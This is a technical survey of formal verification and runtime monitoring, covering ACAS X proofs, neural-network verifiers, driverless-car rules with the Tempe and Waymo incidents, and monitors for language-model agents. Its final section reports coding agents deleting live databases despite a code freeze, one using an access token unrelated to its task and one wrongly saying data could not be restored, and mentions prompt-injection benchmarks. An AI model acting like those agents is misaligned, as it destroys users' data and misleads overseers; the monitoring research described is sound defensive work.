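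Not all of these cases are dangerous, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Passing the check also does not prove the table safe. The comparison covers only the grid points, so Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test rather than a verification. Between those points, interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best choice at any of the surrounding points. The comparison also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds.

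The group and the developers discussed how to build the safe regions into ACAS X itself. One option was a runtime monitor that replaces any advisory outside its safe region with a safe one, if one exists. Another was to give unsafe advisories a prohibitive penalty when computing the table, but it was unclear how large the penalty should be.

### An intruder that manoeuvres

These proofs assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. That describes most aircraft reasonably well most of the time, but it excludes an intruder that is following its own collision-avoidance advice, as both aircraft near Überlingen should have been. Even a small manoeuvre can use up the whole vertical margin of 100 feet. An aircraft that accelerates downwards at 2 feet per second squared, a sixteenth of gravity, moves that far in ten seconds.

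Cleaveland and colleagues replaced the hybrid system with a hybrid game, in which each pilot makes independent decisions while the aircraft move continuously. The proof allows for the intruder's pilot making the worst possible choice, since a confused pilot could do so without intending a collision. In different versions of the game, the intruder can change its vertical speed or its horizontal direction. The team proved, again in KeYmaera X, that from certain regions the pilot receiving the advice has a winning strategy for avoiding a near-collision.

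The proof still needs a limit on how hard the intruder can manoeuvre, since nobody can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft. A winning strategy also shows only that a successful manoeuvre exists, and the pilot still has to choose it, whereas the 2016 theorem covers every way a pilot might comply with the advice.

### Verifying a neural network

The table is too big for the computers on board. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that the raw output of the optimisation is hundreds of gigabytes, whereas a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Even a heavily reduced table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, exceeds 2 gigabytes. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. These networks need little memory, but they can produce wrong scores for some inputs.

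These networks consist mostly of units called ReLUs. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a toy network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two units:

a = max(0, x − 0.5)
b = max(0, 0.5 − x)

The network's output is y = a + b, and y must never exceed 0.5. When x is at least 0.5, b is zero and y = x − 0.5. When x is at most 0.5, a is zero and y = 0.5 − x. In each case the network reduces to a linear formula, and the requirement clearly holds.

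A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ such cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an SMT solver for neural networks. An SMT solver decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula, and here the formula describes an input that violates the requirement. Reluplex starts from the linear constraints and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. If it finds that no violating input exists, the requirement holds for every input in the range, including those between the grid points.

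Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten requirements on the 45 early ACAS Xu networks. One was that a network should advise a sharp right turn if an intruder is close and approaching from the left. Christensen and colleagues note that Reluplex's computing time grows exponentially with network size, which in practice restricts it to small networks and limited input regions.

Many newer tools first calculate rough bounds. In the toy network, a and b each lie between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 1, which is too loose. If the tool splits the input range at 0.5 and repeats the calculation, in each half one of the units is always zero, and the bound on y falls to 0.5. The tool needs to split further only where the bounds are still too loose.

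Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds with splitting, beat seven other tools on benchmarks that still included the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou, from a team that includes Katz, came third. A proof about a network also depends on the verifier being correct. Another team found that Marabou's entry could miss counterexamples on one benchmark, and Marabou's developers traced the problem to an outside optimisation program.

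In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability that a neural network meets a requirement when its inputs contain random errors, such as sensor noise. They divide the possible inputs into boxes and prove that as many as possible are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the safe boxes contain 97 per cent of the probability and the unsafe ones 1 per cent, the probability of meeting the requirement lies between 97 and 99 per cent. They tested the method on ACAS Xu networks, among others.

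### From the network to the aircraft

A requirement on the network covers only its advice at a single moment. The network might correctly advise a sharp right turn, then advise a left turn a second later because the first turn changed the intruder's bearing. Each piece of advice could meet its requirement while the sequence leads to a collision. Other methods analyze the network together with the aircraft's motion, but their guarantees usually cover only a few seconds.

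*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) connects the two kinds of proof. The method starts with rules already proved safe for the moving aircraft, such as the safe regions, and derives from them a requirement on the network alone. In every state the safety proof covers, the network must give only advice that the rules allow. In the earlier example, it may advise a climb of 1,500 feet per minute only if h < (r − 500)/32 − 139. If a network verifier proves this for the whole continuous range of inputs, the rules' safety guarantee also applies to the network, with no time limit.

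Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The condition in the example is linear because the closing speed is always 800 feet per second. If the closing speed can vary, the formula has to divide by it, and the first seconds of the climb add a squared term. Teuber and colleagues approximate these nonlinear conditions with linear ones and use exact calculation where the approximation might have produced a false counterexample.

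Applied to networks for vertical collision avoidance, the method proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios. Other scenarios were unsafe, and for these the tool listed every region of inputs in which the network's advice broke the rules. Designers can use this list to retrain the network or to decide where a backup controller should take over. The guarantee depends on the assumptions behind the original rules. For example, if the rules come from the 2016 safe regions, the guarantee holds only when the intruder flies straight.

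### Safety nets and certification

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, take a simpler approach. They train a network on every entry in the table, run it on those same entries, and store the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. In flight, a program first looks for the current state in this list of errors and uses the network only if the state is not there. They call the combination a safety net. They want the network to memorise its training data, which engineers normally try to prevent.

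They built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems based on early versions of ACAS X for horizontal and vertical advice.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the error list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

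Both would fit in the memory of current aircraft computers. The VCAS error list has more than 800,000 entries because it covers 2.23 per cent of about 36 million points. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the whole VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB. But HCAS and VCAS are much smaller than the real systems. HCAS gives both aircraft the same fixed speed, and a comparable part of the full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion points instead of 53,792.

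The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on what developers must show before it certifies a learned component. One objective is a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. EASA acknowledges that such statistical limits are usually too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net meets the objective with certainty, because they have checked every possible input on the grid and corrected every error. Even a poor network would pass, though it would need a longer list of corrections.

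This is a strong argument about copying the table, but it doesn't establish whether the table's advice is safe. A perfect copy of version 13 of ACAS X would have reproduced all the counterexamples that Jeannin and colleagues found.

The guarantee also covers only the grid points. A real aircraft is almost always between them, and the safety net uses the advice for the nearest one. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced, so rounding could change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that shifts the intruder's assumed position about 785 feet sideways, more than the 500-foot radius of the exclusion zone.

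Damour and colleagues built an earlier safety net for ACAS Xu in 2021, with a guarantee that covers continuous regions, including the states between the grid points. They divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used network verifiers to check that the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box. Any box they could not verify went into the list of exceptions. However, they did this for only one value of the time until the aircraft pass and one fixed speed for each aircraft. Christensen and colleagues covered every time value in the HCAS and VCAS tables but left continuous regions for future work.

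## Driverless cars on public roads and the proved safe distance

Nobody can fully predict how other people on the road will behave, so a designer cannot promise that a driverless car will never be in a crash. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of driving rules and proved that a car obeying them never causes a crash. Official documents describe two failures on American roads in enough detail to test this idea. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and from 2025 Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses.

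### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations, published the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

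| Seconds before impact | Herzberg classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane and stationary, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
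| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away. The software used an object's class, which suggested a likely goal, and its earlier positions to predict where it would go. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded those positions, so it had no speed or direction for the object and treated it as stationary. When the class stayed the same for long enough to give a direction, the software got the goal wrong because it assumed she would travel along the traffic lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do.

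The software did not assign a goal to pedestrians who were outside a crosswalk. It could have predicted a crossing from Herzberg's movement only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. The NTSB concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently, and it relied on the operator to react in the meantime. After the delay, the software's maximum permitted braking of 7 m/s² could not prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Police calculated that the car could have braked at about 9 m/s² on that road. If it had braked at that rate from the start of the delay, it would have needed about 21 metres to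 stop and had about 22, although real brakes take a moment to reach full force.

Volvo's emergency braking was off because Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's self-driving system. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if a collision is unavoidable. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new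 version would have begun braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop and wait for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is extended. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation into Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. One of Waymo's cars in Atlanta had driven around a stopped bus while children were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought other such incidents had very likely occurred.

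Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's software had features to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, after a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

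The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations in the following eight weeks and to no collisions. It installed a correction on every car between 5 and 17 November, after validation described in the filing as "successful". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the fixes sufficient and refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts.

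On 12 January 2026, with the correction installed, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

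On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools documented six, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA keeps its own total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026. The safety researcher Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

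### Rules for not causing a crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin with a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars on every side. If one of those drivers steers into it, it may have no way to escape, and the only way to rule this out is to stay in the car park. They therefore ask for less. The law of negligence requires people to take reasonable care, and a driver may make reasonable assumptions about what others will do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, puts numbers on those assumptions. It consists of five rules:

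1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not rely on having priority if someone fails to give way.
4. Allow for road users who may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash that can be prevented without causing another.

The first rule requires a safe following distance. Suppose one car follows another in a single lane, with the rear car moving at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The front car suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking the rear car has to allow for. In the worst case the rule permits, the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate a for a reaction time ρ, then brakes at b, the weakest braking it guarantees.

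1. During the reaction time, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
2. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/2b before it stops. The rear car therefore travels another (v_r + aρ)²/2b.
3. The front car travels v_f²/2B.
4. The front car brakes harder, so once the rear car is the faster of the two, it stays faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the very end.

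The rear car avoids a collision if the gap at the start is larger than the difference between the two cars' travel:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

If the result is negative, any gap is enough. In this example, both cars drive at 20 m/s (45 mph), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, and the maximum acceleration is 3 m/s². The rear car is guaranteed to brake at at least 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at at most 8 m/s².

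d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

Most of this distance is needed because the rear car is guaranteed to brake only half as hard as the car ahead might. If it were also guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s², 14 metres would be enough. Some cars can brake harder than the 8 m/s² assumed for B, and the proof doesn't apply when one of them is in front. Making B infinite, as if every car ahead could stop instantly, would remove this risk but raise the distance to 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to choose the values, since these determine what every driver may assume about the others.

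### A wet road

The values can also change with the weather, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not give any for rain. Suppose a wet road reduces both cars' braking by a quarter, so that b is 3 m/s² and B is 6 m/s². The braking distances become 77 and 33 metres, and the safe distance rises from 43 to 54 metres. If the front car has better tyres and can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 62 metres.

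A car that still uses the dry-road values will leave a gap of only 43 metres. In the worst case, with both cars' braking reduced by a quarter, it hits the stationary car in front at about 8 m/s, or 18 mph. The proof's assumption about the rear car's brakes is then false. To avoid this, the car has to detect that the road is wet or always drive as if it were.

### From a distance to a guarantee

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. While the gap is larger, the rear car may drive without restriction. When the gap falls to d, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must wait until the gap is safe before setting off.

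The proof is by induction over these episodes. Each episode starts with a gap that is still just large enough, and d is calculated for the worst that can follow, so the cars do not collide during the response. At the end, the rear car is either at a safe distance or standing still, and the same argument applies to the next episode. The proof assumes only that the front car never brakes harder than B and never reverses.

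Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a safe sideways distance in the same way, and count a situation as dangerous only if both distances are too small. They also prove that if every car on a multi-lane road follows the rules, no two cars collide. A car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest limit, without considering every combination of what its neighbours might do. The rules do not depend on how the car plans its route or was trained, so a runtime monitor could enforce them on a learned driving policy.

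*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the original paper describes the cars' motion in equations but never states the rules in logic, so nobody can derive their consequences. It therefore restates the rules in deontic logic, which deals with obligation and permission. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the lengthwise rule in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover also used for ACAS X. It then refines the model into Python code in steps that preserve the proof, and uses monitors to detect where a simulated car departs from the model.

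### What the rules would have required in Tempe

Uber's car was travelling at about 20 m/s, so the values from the example apply here too. To stop for an obstacle that does not move out of the way, the car needs 68 metres, the sum of the first three terms of the formula. According to the NTSB, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, when Herzberg was already on the road. RSS often gives cars priority over pedestrians on roads like this one, but under the third rule a car must brake for anyone who steps onto the road at a safe distance, regardless of who has priority. With correct data, a car obeying the rules would have had to brake, and would have stopped in time.

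The data were wrong, however. For most of those seconds, the software recorded either a stationary object outside the car's path or a vehicle driving straight ahead in the next lane. Neither would have required the car to brake. The proof takes the position, speed and direction of every road user as given, so even a planner with a flawless proof could have kept the car's speed unchanged until about 1.5 seconds before impact.

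Filling in the formula might still have shown Uber's engineers the effect of one of their decisions. If the software suppresses braking for a second, then ρ is at least 1 second, and the stopping distance rises from 68 to 88 metres. The car then has to recognise a pedestrian 20 metres earlier to make up for the delay, though avoiding false alarms may justify this.

### What they would have required near a school bus

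None of the five rules mentions school buses. A car that creeps past one at 5 mph, and can stop at once if a child appears, may satisfy all five while breaking the law. The fourth rule limits the car's speed, because a child could be hidden behind the bus, but it does not tell the car to wait. Someone would have to write another rule:

□ (bus signals on → the car does not pass)

This would not have been enough in the autumn of 2025, when Waymo's software already stopped for school buses but gave priority to getting out of their way. Formal analysis is well suited to this kind of fault. Suppose the designers write in logic that the car must stay put while the bus's signals are on and must move whenever it is impeding a priority vehicle. A model checker or an SMT solver would quickly find that these requirements conflict when the vehicle being impeded is the school bus. It could find the fault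 even before a new release changed the predictions and exposed it, because the model can allow any prediction, just as the SPIN model of Remote Agent allowed the scheduler to switch threads at any point. Waymo's filing describes the priorities only in general terms, so it is hard to judge how easily engineers could extract them from the software.

In the January 2026 incident, by contrast, the car had stopped and was waiting. The rule would have kept it there only if it had recorded the signals as on, but a human assistant told it they were off. No proof about the car's decisions could have prevented this, although the designers could have required the car to wait whenever the assistant's answer conflicted with its own camera data, or whenever there was any doubt.

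Other Waymo recalls had similar causes. On faster roads, its cars sometimes slowed for a flooded lane but did not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones, either because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards (a conflict between requirements) or because they did not recognise the zone (a failure of perception).

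### The reply about sensing

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that sensing errors can cause crashes, but treat them as a separate problem that is easier to test. Other drivers react to what the car does, so recordings made with one version of the planner may not be valid for testing the next. The planner has much less effect on what a camera detects, so engineers can test new sensing software on old recordings for which they know the correct output.

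Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want at least two independent subsystems to detect every object. Suppose each subsystem misses a dangerous object in one hour out of 31,600. If their errors are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, about 95,000 hours of recordings without a miss would be enough to establish the rate for each subsystem, which is close to the 100,000 or so hours that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give for their method.

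The independence assumption is a weak point here, as it was for the detectors that look for leaked personal information. In Tempe, both the radar and the laser scanner detected Herzberg, and the software reported no sensor failures. The error arose later, in classification and prediction, and a second sensor does not help if its data pass through the same faulty step. The two subsystems would have to stay separate until the car decides whether to brake.

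Measurement errors are easier to deal with. If the gap may be 2 metres shorter than measured and the car ahead 1 m/s slower, putting the worst values into the formula raises the safe distance from 43 to 48 metres, and the proof applies again. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, cites several extensions, including one for uncertain perception and another for safe swerving. But this kind of margin needs a limit on the error, and nobody has a convincing limit for how wrong a classification can be.

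### Standards, regulators and miles driven

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no standard covered whether an automated car makes safe decisions. The main automotive standard, ISO 26262, dealt with hardware faults and software bugs. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions about other road users that models like RSS must consider, such as how hard a car ahead might brake. It leaves others to choose the values for these assumptions, so it does not settle how large B should be.

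American regulators have mostly acted after something has gone wrong. In 2019 the NTSB found that NHTSA's guidance gave no way to evaluate a driving system, and it called for requirements on companies that test such systems on public roads. NHTSA (2020) quotes this recommendation in its reply. In the school bus case, NHTSA has used its general powers over vehicle defects. Waymo's recall filing describes the fault, lists dates and states that the new software corrects it. The filing includes no formal rule and no evidence from the validation that preceded the release.

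Companies mainly offer the public statistical evidence. In December 2025 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Peña was also confident that they were safer than human drivers around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, and at two million miles a week they would reach about 240 million by December 2026. That is enough to compare injury rates, because injuries are far more common than deaths. Such figures also cover the whole car in real traffic, including its perception, which the proof of RSS leaves out.

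Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it hopeless to prove safety by mileage. They estimate that human drivers have a fatal crash about once in a million hours, and assume that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this would take at least a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. Waymo would need almost 300 years at two million miles a week. This argument depends heavily on the thousandfold target. By the same calculation, demonstrating a tenfold improvement would take 300 million miles, or about three years, and a car ten times safer than a human driver would already save many lives.

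Their other objection, that the count must restart whenever the planning software changes, is harder to answer. The 100 million miles Waymo had driven by July 2025 were no evidence about the release that reached most of its cars that September. Twelve citations in about nine weeks, or 18 million miles, works out to one every 1.5 million miles. At that rate, a million-mile test drive before the release would have had about an even chance of missing the fault, although citations undercount the incidents.

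Crash rates would not have revealed that the cars were passing school buses, because none of those cars hit anyone. The rates do include a collision on 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, California, when a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school. The car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, and NTSB investigators report that the child had minor injuries.

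## Language-model agents that damage live systems, and monitors that check each action

An agent built on a language model can issue any command its computer will accept, whereas a driverless car can steer, brake and accelerate, and ACAS X chooses from 16 advisories. Companies now give such language-model agents access to the databases their businesses run on, and some agents have deleted those databases. A runtime monitor can check each command before it runs, and recent monitors come with proofs about the rules they enforce.

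### How a language-model agent works

A program runs the language model in a loop. It gives the model a text containing the user's request, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs the call, adds the result to the text and gives the text back to the model. This continues until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

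A language-model agent works in an open-ended environment. A single command can start a script that changes thousands of files or contacts a remote server. Tool calls can return any text, including emails and web pages written by strangers, and the model may follow an instruction in that text as if the user had given it. Testers can't list every possible state, as they could for a robot in a corridor, so they can only sample them. The user's rules are also part of the model's input text, and the model usually follows them, but nothing in the loop forces it to.

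### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies, spent nine days building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." According to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions also required the agent to show its changes and get permission first. The published accounts give this sequence:

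1. The agent queries the database and gets empty results.
2. It runs the command "npm run db:push" without asking.
3. The live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies are gone.
4. The agent tells Lemkin that nobody can restore them. Lemkin tries Replit's rollback function anyway, and it works.

This harmless-looking command is a "push" command, which changes a database's structure to match a description in the program's code. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, explains that push commands are meant for development and delete any data that does not fit the new structure.

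Written instructions were the only safeguard against the agent's actions. SaaStr reports that the app under development and the live app shared a database, that the agent could access it directly, and that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible", according to Fortune (2025). The reason the agent ran the command is unknown. When Lemkin asked, it replied that it had "panicked", but this reply is also generated text, not a record of what caused the command. According to The Stack, Lemkin never published the full prompts or the full sequence of events.

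Replit then began giving each app separate databases for development and live use. Its agent now reads live data through a read-only copy, according to Replit's documentation. The agent therefore cannot delete live data, whatever command it runs.

A similar deletion hit PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, in April 2026. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, the agent found that its login details did not match. Notebookcheck reports that it did not ask what to do. It found an access token in files unrelated to its task and used it to send a command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that this one command deleted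 both the live database and its backups, and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed such deletions. It adds that the data was eventually recovered, and warns that some details come from the agent's own output. Afterwards the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, so here too the rules were text that the model could read and still not follow. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reports a later incident in which an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition.

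### A rule that would have stopped the deletion

A runtime monitor sits between the language model and its tools. It keeps a trace, a record of events such as tool calls, their results and the user's approvals. Before a call runs, the monitor checks whether adding it to the trace would violate the specification, and blocks the call if it would.

The symbol ◇ looks forward in time, and temporal logic also has a symbol that looks back: ◆, read "at some earlier time". A rule for Lemkin's database could be

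□ (destructive(c, d) → ◆ approved(c, d))

or in words: always, if the agent calls a command c that can destroy data in database d, the owner has already approved that command for that database. An invented trace shows how it works.

| Time | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | The agent reads the list of executives | Allowed, because reading destroys nothing |
| Monday 10:01 | The agent calls for a push to the live database | Blocked, because there is no approval |
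| Monday 10:05 | The owner approves a push to the live database | Added to the trace |
| Monday 10:06 | The agent calls for the push again | Allowed |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The agent calls for another push | Allowed |

The monitor would have stopped the deletion at 10:01. It can always block a command, and blocking one never breaks this rule, so unlike the corridor robot's shield, it does not need to look ahead.

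The owner probably didn't want the monitor to allow Tuesday's push. Under this rule an approval never expires, because ◆ reaches back to the start of the trace. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so the owner could require an approval from the past ten minutes, and the monitor would block the push.

The guarantee holds only if the monitor recognizes destructive commands and receives approvals directly from the owner, not through the agent. Searching for words like "delete" or "drop" would miss "npm run db:push", which can be destructive but contains neither.

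### Rules about one call and rules about the history

Many existing monitors use simpler rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentSpec as a language for rules about the current call. Typical rules in such systems block any payment above a set amount, allow only the tools on a list, or require the user's consent before a deletion. They check the call itself and at most a flag set earlier in the session. Such rules would have been enough at Replit if someone had classed the push as a deletion, but they are not enough when the harm comes from a combination of ordinary calls. For example, whether a payment is safe may depend on where the agent got the account number.

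Monitors can reduce harm considerably without preventing all of it. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules on language-model agents. In one of the studies, on household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65.37 per cent, so about a third of them still happened.

Kekatos and colleagues tested whether rules about the history do better. They replayed recorded runs from three public benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric temporal logic. AgentDojo covers office work, banking, travel and messaging, and its attacks plant instructions in material the agent reads. STAC contains 483 sequences in which individually harmless calls are followed by a harmful one. R-Judge consists of agent records labelled safe or unsafe, including some from smart homes. The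 five rules all had the same form as the database rule above, requiring earlier approval for deleting data, switching off protections, making payments, sending data out and changing device settings.

In AgentDojo's runs with the language model GPT-4o, at least one rule fired in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1 per cent), but also in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 per cent). The problem is clearest in the banking tasks, where rules fired in 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of harmless runs.

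The cause was that AgentDojo's recordings never include an approval, so the right-hand side of each rule is always false, and "no payment without an earlier approval" becomes "no payment". Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. In one STAC sequence, which has a fuller record, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, makes a call to confirm the deletion and then deletes the entry. The rule correctly raises no alarm, because the confirmation comes before the deletion.

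On STAC, the rules flagged the harmful last step in 347 of the 483 sequences. Two other monitors flagged the same 347, and one of them, VeriMon, has a formally verified core. Errors in the monitoring software therefore probably don't explain the false alarms.

More specific rules, such as one about where a payee's details came from, distinguished attacks from ordinary work better when the trace held the necessary information. These rules also need a trace that nobody has tampered with. Kekatos and colleagues therefore linked each payee to the lookup that returned it, which made their rule withstand the tampering they tested without adding false alarms. They conclude that the contents of the trace matter as much as the language of the rules, and propose twelve fields that every trace should include. The benchmarks they examined rarely record approvals and never record times, so they can't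 be used to test a ten-minute limit.

### Tether

*Tether* addresses the problem of knowing what a command will do. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, most of them at Google DeepMind or Google, run each command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. The command runs on a disposable copy of the file system, and a local program holds back anything it tries to send over the network.
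2. Tether records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file.
3. It translates them into a sequence of 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy, delete and upload.
4. The monitor checks these actions against a policy. If it allows them all, the changes become permanent and the network requests go out. Otherwise Tether discards them.

The monitor also gives each file a label, and the label follows the data. In an example from the paper, an agent may upload a public status report to an outside website but must not upload the company's inventory, which is labeled Sensitive. The agent uploads the report, and the monitor allows it. The agent then copies the inventory into the report. The monitor allows this too, but raises the report's label to Sensitive. When the agent repeats the upload command, the monitor blocks it. A rule that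 checked only the current call could not tell the two uploads apart, because the commands are identical.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. They proved, for instance, that adding a permissive rule never overrides a refusal, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a blocked action changes no labels.

They also proved seven requirements for the policy of 24 rules that they used in their experiments. One is that data labelled Secret never reaches the language model. The labels are ranked Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. Let T be the highest label among everything the model has received so far. The requirement is then

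□ (T ≤ Sensitive)

and the proof is a short example of an invariant. T is at most Sensitive at the start. When the agent reads a file with label s, the new value of T is the higher of T and s. The policy allows the read only if s is at most Sensitive, so the new value is too. The same argument applies to data received from the network, and no other action changes T. The requirement therefore holds after any number of actions, whatever the language model does. A language model wrote the proofs for the policy, and Lean checked them.

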